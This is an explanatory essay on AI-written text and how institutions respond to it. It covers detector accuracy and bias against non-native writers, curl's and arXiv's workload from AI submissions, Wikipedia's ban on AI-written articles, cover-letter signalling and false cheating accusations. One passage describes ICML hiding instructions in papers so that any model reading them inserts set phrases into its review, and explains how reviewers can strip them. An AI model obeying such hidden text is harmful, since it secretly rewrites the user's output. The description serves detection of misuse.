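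The strongest sign of AI text was a stray "RT", the old Twitter marker for a repost. It appeared in 10.8% of the AI posts and none of the human ones, because a cleaning step had deleted usernames the model had invented but left the marker behind. When Zhou and Zhan removed such traces and retrained the detector, its score on that comparison fell to 0.59.

In 7% of the sets, the factual AI post and the proofread human post were identical, so no detector could tell them apart. Zhou and Zhan tested open detectors and fairly small models, so Pangram or a frontier model might do better, but the posts averaged about 15 words, which leaves little evidence for any detector to use.

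Responders should treat a detector's result as one uncertain signal at most. They should instead trust claims backed by other evidence, and sources who are accountable for what they post.

### Tools that ignore origin

Corroboration means looking for other evidence of a claim. If three independent accounts report that a bridge has collapsed, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If one person runs all three accounts, that chance is still 10%. Corroboration therefore protects against a single false report but not against many fake accounts, so a call to someone who lives by the bridge is better evidence than a fourth post.

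A platform can also give more weight to accounts with a record of accurate posts. This reduces the influence of throwaway accounts, but a patient attacker could have a model post accurate weather updates for a year and then use the account to spread one lie. The system also gives less weight to honest newcomers, who start with no record.

In an invitation system, an existing member has to vouch for each newcomer. Mass sign-ups become difficult if members lose privileges when their guests misbehave. But people without contacts can't get in. In 2023, Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, considered the related idea of accepting stories only from people who had submitted before. He rejected it because it would have shut out new writers.

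Posting limits stop a single account from flooding a site, but someone with a hundred accounts can get around them, so they depend on the checks that tie accounts to people.

Deposits make it expensive to flood a magazine with submissions, even for someone with many accounts. Suppose a magazine pays $800 for a story, and a spammer's stories sell once in 10,000 tries. Each submission earns the spammer an average of 8 cents. If the magazine took a $1 deposit and kept it whenever a submission was plainly worthless, the spammer would lose money, while a serious writer would get the dollar back. But the deposit wouldn't deter a government that wanted to plant propaganda, and some honest writers live in countries where it's hard to send the dollar.

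Sampling saves work when one person submits a lot. Say a contributor adds 200 encyclopedia articles, and 30% of them cite invented sources. An editor who checks ten at random will find at least one bad article with probability

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%,$$

and can then hold back the rest. Sampling is good at catching careless bulk production. If only 5% of the articles were bad, the same ten checks would find one just 40% of the time, and sampling is no use against someone who submits a single text.

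Liability means that whoever publishes a false or unlawful text can face a lawsuit or a penalty, as lawyers do for what they file in court. It works best against identifiable businesses with money to lose and does little against an anonymous account abroad. Making platforms liable for everything their users post would give them a reason to delete lawful posts they had no time to check.

### Cheap writing, expensive reviewing

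The main objection to judging text on its merits is that somebody still has to read it, even with all of these tools. A model can take a minute to write a report that an expert needs a day to assess.

In the first 20 days of February 2023, the magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 500 machine-written stories and roughly 700 others, and its editor closed submissions. An editor could have rejected the machine-written stories on quality because they were bad, but would have had to open each one. The magazine reopened in March and kept its ban on AI writing.

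The software project curl is a better test, because its maintainers no longer care whether AI wrote a report. curl is a free program for moving data across the internet, with billions of installations. In 2025 the project began to receive many confident reports of security flaws that didn't exist. One described a crash in a function that wasn't in the code. The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to less than 5%, according to the Russian news item *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). The project paid a bounty for real vulnerabilities and charged nothing for false reports, so anyone with a chatbot could submit one without risking money. It ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

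Daniel Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk reports had mostly stopped by April. Ending the bounty may have helped, but it's hard to say how much because models also improved over those months. The workload didn't shrink. Reports came in at about double the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities. Very roughly, that is six times as many vulnerabilities to fix as when the confirmed share was at its lowest.

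In October, Stenberg (2026) reported in *ignore the slop* that all of the hundreds of recent security reports to curl had involved AI to some extent. He refused to dismiss them for that reason, because ignoring a real vulnerability would leave curl's users exposed. That risk is a clear reason to judge text by its content.

It also shows how much work that can take. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours to days to process, and the better ones take longer. In *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026, he wrote that about ten arrived every day during one stretch in October. At three hours each, that is 30 hours of work a day for a small team, which had already refused all vulnerability reports in July to rest.

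In response, to limit demands on its time, the team has asked people since 26 October to post less serious vulnerabilities in public, where volunteers can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws. The team also limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI.

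Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that in early November a scanning service run by Anthropic, which the curl team had signed up for, sent the team 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one gave advice that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Catching that one took a knowledgeable reader, because the other 44 were mostly sensible.

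The rate of reports fell later that month, with eight in one week, none of them a real vulnerability, according to *Daniel's week* of November 21, 2026. Anthropic's service then sent another 25 findings. The team postponed them until after its next release, Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of December 5, 2026.

Defenders of judging by content can reply that AI makes reviewing easier too. Many reports to curl now include a short program that triggers the problem, so a maintainer can run it to confirm that something goes wrong. The project uses AI tools to help review code, and this year it has merged changes from a record number of people, more than 200, many of whom had help from AI. But people still approve every change, and Stenberg now spends more of his time reviewing what the newcomers send. Someone also has to judge whether a reported problem could ever hurt a real user, and Stenberg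 finds that models are still bad at this.

A reviewer working alone has even fewer options. Newsroom America reported in November that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had temporarily stopped accepting reports of errors in his books because readers using AI could produce them faster than he could check them.

### arXiv's limits

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, has the same problem on a larger scale. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, as Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported. The latest batch generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. arXiv allows authors to use AI as a tool, so it couldn't solve this by banning AI text even with a perfect detector.

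Since 1 October it has instead allowed each person two submissions a month, in every subject. Rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators have to look at them too. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap and says there used to be a practical limit on how quickly anyone could write papers. 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet QbitAI that the staff also complained of thin papers and "salami" papers, which split one piece of research into several. A monthly limit gives authors a reason to combine those into one paper.

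The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having their members take turns submitting.

Avasthi (2026) makes a deeper criticism. She argues that someone with AI tools and an automated lab can now get from a question to a result in days, so arXiv has tied the pace of published science to its volunteers' free time. (Avasthi discloses that Claude organised her complaints into a draft, which she then revised.) She's right about the drawback, because a limit on volume treats a careful researcher with three good papers the same as a spammer with three bad ones. Reading the papers would separate them, but arXiv doesn't have enough people to read them.

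A year earlier, arXiv had begun requiring review articles and position papers in computer science to go through peer review elsewhere first. This rule screens for quality without requiring anyone to guess whether AI wrote a paper, but it moves the reading to journals and conferences, whose own reviewers are short of time and often use AI.

### Rules that still ask about origin

Several institutions that check quality have kept a rule about origin as well:

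| Rule | Acts on | Requires knowing the origin? |
|---|---|---|
| curl: two open code changes per contributor | Volume | No |
| arXiv: two submissions per person a month | Volume | No |
| arXiv: prior peer review for some types of paper | Quality | No |
| Wikipedia: sources must support the text | Quality | No |
| Wikipedia: no AI-generated article text | Origin | Yes |
| *Clarkesworld*, on reopening in 2023: no AI-written stories | Origin | Yes |
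| Conferences: no AI-written reviews, where organisers ban them | Origin | Yes |

English Wikipedia's editors voted 44 to 2 in March 2026 to ban the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles. Editors may still use them for copyediting if they review the changes and the model adds no new content, according to Notabilias' *The draft with nothing behind it* (2026). Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar rule in May. The Ukrainian rule also allows AI translation by editors who know both languages and makes whoever adds a text responsible for it, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026).

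English Wikipedia banned AI-written text mainly because of invented citations. An editor can find those without knowing who wrote the article, by opening the sources, but this is slow. Checking 40 footnotes at five minutes each takes over three hours, while an experienced volunteer may recognise a chatbot's style in a minute. The origin of a text is therefore a quick clue to its quality. If AI text became impossible to identify, Wikipedia could still enforce its rule about sources, but volunteers would lose that clue and have to open far more sources.

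Wikipedia's editors already use some clues besides style. They become suspicious when someone posts five articles of several thousand words each within five minutes, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), an AI-written summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* article. A limit on posting speed would catch that contributor without anyone having to decide whether AI wrote the articles.

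The shortcut also becomes less useful as models improve. Kitson's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (2026) reports that in June Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales acknowledged that newer models make things up less often but said the problem was still "very, very bad". At curl, the maintainers now learn almost nothing from knowing that AI helped write a report, because AI helps with all of them. Wikipedia could reach the same point. Some editors would probably still want the ban, since IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes keeping a purely human-written body of text as one of the ban's aims, and checking citations can't achieve that.

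Machine-learning conferences have tried both approaches. In November 2025, Pangram classified about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. ICLR allowed reviewers to use models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. The disclosure rule depends on reviewers' honesty, but the organisers can hold a reviewer responsible for a false statement whether or not a model wrote it.

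Another conference, ICML, had some of its 2026 reviewers promise not to use models. The organisers then hid instructions in the papers telling any model that read them to include certain phrases in its review. In March they rejected about 500 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the promise. This trap doesn't rely on a model's natural style, so it could keep working after ordinary detectors fail. It catches only people who give a model the whole file and don't check its output, and reviewers who know about the trap can remove the instructions first.

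Judging reviews only on their merits would be fairer, but it takes an unusual amount of work. A review is itself a check on a paper's quality, so an editor who wants to know whether the review is good has to read the paper closely enough to have written the review.

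## What readers and employers lose when origin is unknown

Some people expect readers to lose the ability to draw conclusions from the effort behind a text, even if editors and employers judge every text fairly on its merits. Readers have long taken a careful job application as a sign that the applicant wants the job, and a long, detailed complaint as a sign that something really went wrong. Models can produce both with almost no effort, so if nobody can tell which ones a person wrote, readers can't safely draw either conclusion.

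*The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) sets out this pessimistic view in full. Many institutions were built on the assumption that some evidence is hard to fake. For example, an accounts department could accept a receipt that looked real, but with convincing fakes around, it may have to compare each one with other records. Ferrara calls the extra work of establishing what happened and who said what an "epistemic tax". It affects honest people too, because an employee with a genuine receipt has to wait while someone checks it.

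People without the means to check may believe convincing fakes or disbelieve everything, including what is true. The paradox in Ferrara's title is that distrusting all digital evidence could become rational, even though it makes the truth harder to establish.

Ferrara argues from examples, many of them about faked voices and video, and doesn't measure the tax. The argument is more convincing about growing burdens than about a general collapse of trust. Researchers have studied two of the possible burdens for text in some detail, one in hiring and one in politics.

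### Why a letter can be worth more than its contents

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a demanding action can reveal something that an employer can't observe, if the action is easier for able people than for others.

Suppose half of the applicants for a job are able. Competing employers would pay an able worker $200 and a less able one $100, but they can't tell them apart. Writing a letter tailored to the job takes an able applicant $40 worth of effort. It takes a less able one $120 worth, because they have to work harder to understand what the job involves. Employers pay $200 to anyone who sends a tailored letter and $100 to anyone who doesn't. The table shows each applicant's pay minus the effort.

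| | Able applicant | Less able applicant |
|---|---|---|
| No tailored letter | $100 | $100 |
| Tailored letter, written unaided | $160 | $80 |
| Tailored letter from a model for $1, before employers adjust | $199 | $199 |
| Tailored letter from a model for $1, after employers adjust | $149 | $149 |

Without a model, able applicants write the letter and the others don't bother. The letter therefore sorts them, even if nothing in it is useful to the employer. In general, this sorting happens when the pay gap lies between the two costs:

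$$c_{\text{able}} < w_{\text{high}} - w_{\text{low}} < c_{\text{less able}}.$$

Once a model can write the letter for $1, every applicant sends one. Employers learn nothing from the letters and pay everyone the average value, $150. An able applicant who still writes her own gets no credit because employers can't tell. If they could identify AI-written letters, hers would set her apart. Judging the letters on their merits doesn't help her either, since the model's letter may well be better.

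The example doesn't show that society as a whole loses. One able and one less able applicant together have $260 left when letters take effort and $298 when they don't, because they no longer spend time writing them. The example leaves out the harm, which comes when employers give jobs to the wrong people.

### Cover letters on a freelance site

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for that harm on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a letter and a price. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a button that writes a tailored letter from the job post and the worker's profile, and employers can't see who used it.

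A language model scored the letters on nine criteria. Five were about whether the worker had engaged with that particular job, and these counted double. A letter got no points for tailoring if it was almost identical to another by the same worker. The site's click records also showed how long workers took to apply after opening a job post. Even before ChatGPT, the average was only about a minute and a half.

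Still, the letters worked much as Spence's theory predicts. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A letter one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the price by $25.67. From late March to July 2024, the value of the same advantage had fallen to $14.85. Because scores varied more by then, the value of each extra point had fallen further, by almost two thirds.

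Letters written with the site's AI button scored an average of 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written letters, more time spent went with a lower score, so employers could no longer tell from a letter how much time a worker had spent on the application. That time still predicted a five-star result, but a tailored letter no longer did.

Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed cover letters to estimate who would lose. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers relied more on price, which made it harder for able workers to compete because they tended to have higher costs. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers gained very slightly because lower wages made up for weaker workers, but the market as a whole lost about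 1% of its value.

These figures describe a simulated market in which letters are worthless, whereas real letters still had some value in 2024. The researchers also inferred workers' ability from their prices and effort instead of testing it. If the estimates are roughly right, able workers bear most of the loss, and the total is smaller than pessimists imply. Employers filling permanent jobs often have interviews and references as well, so the effect on them could differ.

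### What employers use instead

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that employers on the same site turned to other signals. They studied 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. After the button appeared, the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 52%, while the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores on the site rose by 22%.

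Tailoring also became a weaker predictor of callbacks for letters written without the button, as one would expect if employers couldn't tell which letters were written with it. The shift was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work, perhaps because they noticed the change sooner.

Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, but they had only about five months of data after the button appeared, and employers could be hiring as many people but choosing different ones. Reputation also seems to be a poor replacement for the letters. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible characteristics in their model explained only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability. Even able newcomers have no reputation on the site.

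Effort was still partly visible. Workers who spent longer editing the button's drafts received more offers, though this could partly reflect which jobs they chose to spend time on. Employers could also test candidates by giving them a short paid job first, as Galdin and Silbert suggest. That would probably reveal more than a cover letter ever did, but employers would have to pay for every candidate they test, which is the kind of expense Ferrara describes as a tax.

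### Calling true reports fake

Readers can also lose by doubting text that is true. When people know that convincing fakes exist, a wrongdoer can dismiss real evidence as fake. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, coined the term "liar's dividend" for this advantage. They wrote mainly about faked audio and video. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) discusses the same kind of denial in international criminal trials.

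*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) turns the dividend into a calculation. It is the probability of fakery that a reasonable voter should still assign to a genuine recording after it has passed whatever check is available. The same calculation works for a leaked memo. Suppose 30% of the memos a voter sees are fakes, all written by AI, while people wrote all the genuine ones. A detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine memos. If a memo passes, the probability that it is fake is

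$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.99} \approx 4\%.$$

Without a working detector, the probability stays at 30%, and a politician who claims a real memo is forged can exploit much more doubt.

This example probably exaggerates how much detectors help. People forged letters and invented quotations long before language models existed, and a politician may now use AI to draft a genuine memo, so knowing whether AI wrote the words wouldn't settle whether the politician sent them.

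Experiments also suggest that false denials worked against written reports before chatbots were common. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments, run between February 2021 and November 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In two of the experiments, some participants watched the remark on video while others read a transcript. Participants then saw either no response from the politician or a false claim, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story misinformation. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what's true, and another blamed the politician's opponents.

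When the scandal was reported in writing, the two versions of the false denial raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations on average. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false denial. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less hostile.

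The claims mostly failed against video. The only gain in four tests was 0.14 standard deviations, when the politician blamed opponents in the November 2022 experiment. Schiff and colleagues had expected video to be more convincing because people think it is harder to fake. They add that the wording may have contributed, since "this video is a deepfake" is a bolder claim than "this story is false". Video generators have improved greatly since 2022, so video may now offer less protection against false denials.

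In the experiments, politicians who called a story misinformation won more support than those who apologised. But the experiments didn't show that this worked better than a plain denial, which politicians have always been able to make. Calling a story misinformation also didn't lower trust in the media compared with saying nothing. However, that trust was already low (23% to 33% of participants), and each person saw only one or two scandals. Years of false denials might have a larger effect. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worry about voters starting to doubt what is real as AI-generated campaign ads spread.

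### How much AI text readers already meet

Some of the loss may already have happened, because readers see a fair amount of AI-written text without knowing it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used the AI detector Pangram to check about 186,000 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 9.1% of them as AI-generated or a mixture of AI and human writing. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

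At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of news articles. Many of the flagged opinion pieces were by prominent guests, including senators and chief executives.

Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles from across the country and found that only seven disclosed any use of AI. Readers might have wanted to know, since 56% of Americans in a Pew survey that the paper cites said they would be less confident in a news article if they knew AI had written it. Their caution has some basis, because flagged articles were about eight times as likely to contain invented claims as those that Pangram classified as human.

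AI search engines can further obscure the origin of text, since they summarise web pages that the user may never open. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They could extract the text of 19,154 of the cited sources, and the AI-text detector Pangram classified about 16% of these as AI-generated. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot.

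The true share may be higher. Allaham and Diakopoulos also tested Pangram on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material, and it missed 31%. That figure assumes all 105 were AI-written, which nobody confirmed.

Both audits depend on a detector, and some of the newspaper study's authors work for Pangram. If detectors failed permanently, nobody could repeat either audit, though estimates based on the vocabulary of a whole collection might keep working for longer.

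### Relying on known sources

If a text alone proves little, readers can pay more attention to who published it. Ferrara expects people to rely more on authenticated channels for important information, which would make a newspaper with a good record more valuable. The search audit offers some support for this. The 25 websites the engines cited most often, including Wikipedia and several government sites, received 23.8% of all citations but made up only 2.9% of the sources Pangram flagged.

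When a text carries a trusted name, readers have someone to complain to and the publisher has a reputation to lose. But the name doesn't guarantee that a person wrote the text, as the opinion pages of the three big newspapers show.

This strategy is hardest on people without an established name. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes a similar point about recordings. Once most genuine recordings carry a signature, readers can trust the signed ones more but have more reason to doubt the unsigned ones. A witness who posts a true account from a new, unsigned profile would face the same suspicion.

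Optimists can also point out that readers have coped with unattributed writing before. *The Federalist* essays appeared in New York newspapers in 1787 and 1788 under the name Publius, and readers had to weigh the arguments without being told who wrote them. *The Economist* still leaves most of its articles unsigned. In both cases readers could hold a publisher responsible, and for arguments and news that may be enough. The comparison is less reassuring for cover letters, because readers of an anonymous pamphlet could at least be sure that a person had put effort into writing it, and an employer reading a cover letter no longer can.

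## False accusations and who bears them

A university that suspects AI wrote an essay has to decide whether to accuse the student, who may have written every word of it, while an employer with the same suspicion about a cover letter can hire someone else without giving a reason. Some critics want universities to stop using detectors, because even a small error rate means accusing innocent people. Defenders answer that teachers will suspect students anyway, and that a good detector is more accurate than a hunch. To choose between these positions, a university needs to know what share of its detector's flags are correct.

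### How often a flag is correct

Schnell calculates what share of flags would be correct for a detector that catches 95% of synthetic essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If a university checks 10,000 essays and 1% are synthetic, the detector flags 95 of the 100 synthetic essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 16% of its 590 flags are correct. If half of the essays are synthetic, it flags 4,750 correctly and 250 wrongly, so 95% of its flags are correct.

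In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $s$ the share of synthetic essays that the detector catches and $f$ its false-positive rate, then

$$\Pr(\text{synthetic} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)f}.$$

A much better detector, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and a 99% catch rate, would flag 99 of the 100 synthetic essays and about one of the 9,900 human ones, so nearly all of its flags would be correct. The table shows the share of correct flags for both detectors.

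| Detector | 1% of essays synthetic | 12% synthetic | 50% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 16% | 72% | 95% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

The middle column uses a figure from a survey of UK undergraduates. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) reports that 12% put AI-generated text straight into assessed work in 2026, up from 3% in 2024. The share of synthetic essays is probably lower, since those students may not have done it every time.

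Whether 72% is good enough depends on how a university weighs false accusations against undetected cheating. If it considers one false accusation as bad as ten undetected cheats, it should accuse on a flag alone only when more than ten in eleven flags (about 91%) are correct. The weaker detector fails that test at a base rate of 12%, and the better one passes easily.

But the better detector's figures hold only if it makes equally few mistakes on everyone's writing. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 students have an unusual style, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of their honest work. If two of the 200 cheat, it will probably flag both, along with about 20 honest students, so only about 9% of the flags in this group are correct. If the errors are independent, an honest student in the group who hands in 20 essays has an 88% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. A test on ordinary prose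 could fail to reveal this problem because it might include nobody who writes that way.

Undisclosed editing can do even more damage. Suppose 1,000 students write their own essays and use a model to correct the grammar, which the course allows. If the detector flags half of these essays, roughly the rate at which Pangram 4 flagged lightly corrected ones in the IdeaLens experiments, that adds 500 flags. Only about one flag in six is then on a synthetic essay, no better than the weaker detector's rate at the start.

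### The evidence on non-native writers

The best-known evidence of unequal errors comes from early detectors. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven of them on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. In the published version, as Schnell reports, the detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays. Of those 91 essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one. The detectors flagged an average of about 5% of the American essays.

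Liang and colleagues suspected that the cause was perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. People writing in a second language often rely on common words and familiar constructions, which makes their prose predictable, and early detectors treated that as a sign of AI. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false-positive rate fell to 11.6%, so a student could have avoided a false accusation by having AI revise the essay. The rate for the American essays rose to 57% when ChatGPT simplified them.

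The study was small, and its two groups differed in age and task as well as in native language. Most of the detectors also relied on GPT-2, already an old model. Bias wasn't inevitable even then. Jiang, a researcher at the testing company ETS, and colleagues built detectors for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. The detectors were close to 100% accurate, and Schnell notes that the researchers found no evidence of a disadvantage for non-native writers, although perplexity was among the features used. The task was easier, since these detectors only had to handle one kind of exam essay and text from ChatGPT.

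A newer test suggests the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran the commercial detector Plagramme on the essays from 2023. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Some of the improvement may be illusory, because the essays have been public since 2023 and a developer could have trained on them. Perplexity doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since it had almost no correlation with Plagramme's scores.

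In Czech, the same detector flagged 2% of essays by non-native speakers and 1% of those by native schoolchildren, a difference that could easily be chance. Non-native writers' Czech was also less predictable than native speakers', probably because they made more grammatical errors, which are harder for a language model to predict. One detector that Al Ali and colleagues trained themselves seemed to favour native speakers until the researchers replaced an unusual space character in the schoolchildren's essays. The detector then did worse on the native speakers.

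The risk of a false accusation can depend heavily on the detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), one of whom works for the editing company Wordvice, tested 13 openly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to the company. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the detector. Editing by a native speaker lowered one detector's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The study shows that human editing alone can change a detector's result, but it doesn't measure bias against non-native speakers because it included no papers by native speakers.

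Averages across detectors are hard to apply to any single detector. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review about medical students, gives median false-positive rates of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native speakers across six experiments. A medical school can't work out from those medians how often its own detector is wrong.

Autistic writers have also reported that detectors flag their work unusually often. To test this, Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI built for GPT-2. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from similar general forums. This small gap remained when they compared passages of equal length, but they couldn't confirm who was autistic or rule out AI use in the newer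 posts. A current detector might show a larger gap or none.

Turnitin matters more in practice because so many universities use it. *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content* (Luckhurst, 2026) describes a test of 81 essays in which Turnitin flagged none of the fully human ones. That is encouraging, but a detector that wrongly flags almost 4% of human essays could have got the same result by luck, even if 80 of the essays had been human. The 61.3% figure clearly no longer describes good detectors, but a university with many international students still has reason to test its detector on their writing before relying on it.

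### Shown errors and disputed ones

False accusations are harder to count than false flags because it's rarely possible to prove who wrote a disputed text. One clear error came in late 2022, when the science writer Janelle Shane ran excerpts from her own book through a detector. It labeled one passage machine-generated with 98.7% confidence, according to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). Shane had written the passage herself, and the book came out three years before ChatGPT. The computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch told NPR that text from a model's training data is unusually predictable to that model, so a detector that relies on predictability can mistake published work for AI writing.

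A prospective client told Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter, that several detectors had flagged her writing sample. McGraw says that she wrote it herself and that she lost a larger job because of the flags, but the client told NPR that the reasons were experience and fit. McGraw now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping to make her writing look more human.

The number of students wrongly accused at Australian Catholic University is unknown. Internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct there in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI (Bergin, 2025, *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*). The university called these figures "substantially overstated" and said it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, including any case in which Turnitin's AI detector was the only evidence. According to the documents, staff regularly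 relied on the detector's report alone.

A dismissal doesn't prove that the student was innocent, and some innocent students may have accepted a penalty. But the process harmed even students the university cleared. The university took six months to clear Madeleine, a nursing student, and her transcript read "results withheld" in the meantime. She believes this is partly why she didn't get a graduate job. A paramedic student produced dozens of pages of evidence to answer one report that had marked 84% of an essay as AI. Officials asked some students for their internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

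Students accused of cheating can suffer whether or not they did it. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes a study of formal investigations into all kinds of misconduct at two Australian universities.

### What courts have decided

In January 2026, a New York court ruled for Orion Newby, an autistic student at Adelphi University. Turnitin had rated one of his history essays 100% AI-generated, while two other detectors had rated it human-written. Newby said he had written it with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. His professor reported that Newby had admitted using the writing software Grammarly, but Newby says he told the professor that a tutor had helped him.

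In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge (Marber, 2026) annulled the university's finding against Newby and ordered it to clear his record. The professor had emailed Newby after the finding to encourage him to contest it, which the judge thought undermined the accusation. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice and ignored the results from the other two detectors. The same official had decided both the case and the appeal.

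None of this establishes who wrote the essay. New York courts ask only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules. The decision doesn't call the allegations "completely false". Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) attributed that finding to the judge, but Newsday's report attributes the words to Newby.

His win was unusual, as Plagiarism Today points out, because American courts have been reluctant to overturn universities' decisions about academic integrity. Newby's mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs. Most students couldn't afford that. The penalty was only a plagiarism workshop, but a second offence could have led to expulsion.

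An earlier ruling favored a school that had better evidence. In November 2024 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to order Hingham High School to raise a student's grade while his parents' lawsuit continued. Turnitin had flagged his history project, and the teacher had also found citations to books that don't exist and a revision history showing about 52 minutes of work, when most classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The family mainly disputed whether the school's rules had forbidden AI, so the judge didn't have to rely on a detector to establish that the student had used it.

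### A clue, or no detector at all

Many defenders of detectors think their results should only be used to start an inquiry. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* says a high score prompts further investigation, in which the student may have to explain the essay. Do, who runs an education technology company, says a university should also publish the false-positive rate it assumes and shouldn't make students prove their innocence.

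The best argument for keeping detectors is that a flag from a good one is strong evidence. It multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-written by $s/f$, which is 19 for the weaker detector in the table and 9,900 for the better one. A university that ignores this evidence protects some innocent students, but it also leaves honest students competing for grades with people who cheat.

In practice, though, a detector's result can become the only evidence against a student, as it apparently did at Australian Catholic University. A University of Melbourne student told the student union, UMSU, about a hearing that lasted around five minutes. Someone from the university acknowledged that the detection technology was unreliable, and the university dropped the allegation the following week. The right to reply worked in the end, but the student still had to face an accusation that apparently had little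 evidence behind it. Replying is also difficult when the only evidence is a score, because the student can't question how the detector reached it and may have no drafts to show.

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023. It had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin the year before, and Do reports the university's calculation that a 1% false-positive rate would mean around 750 false flags. That is the maximum at that rate, because the rate applies only to papers written by people. *Trusting AI to detect AI* (2026) also concludes that current detectors are inadequate for high-stakes assessment, though mainly because a mixture of edits let up to 88% of AI text go undetected. That finding is a reason not to trust a clean result, but it matters less for how a university should treat a flag.

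A ban on detectors doesn't stop teachers from suspecting students. Newby's professor also thought the essay lacked the voice he associated with Newby "(or any college student)". A teacher's judgment may be much less accurate than software, and a teacher who rarely uses models may only be guessing, like the inexperienced readers in the experiment by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer.

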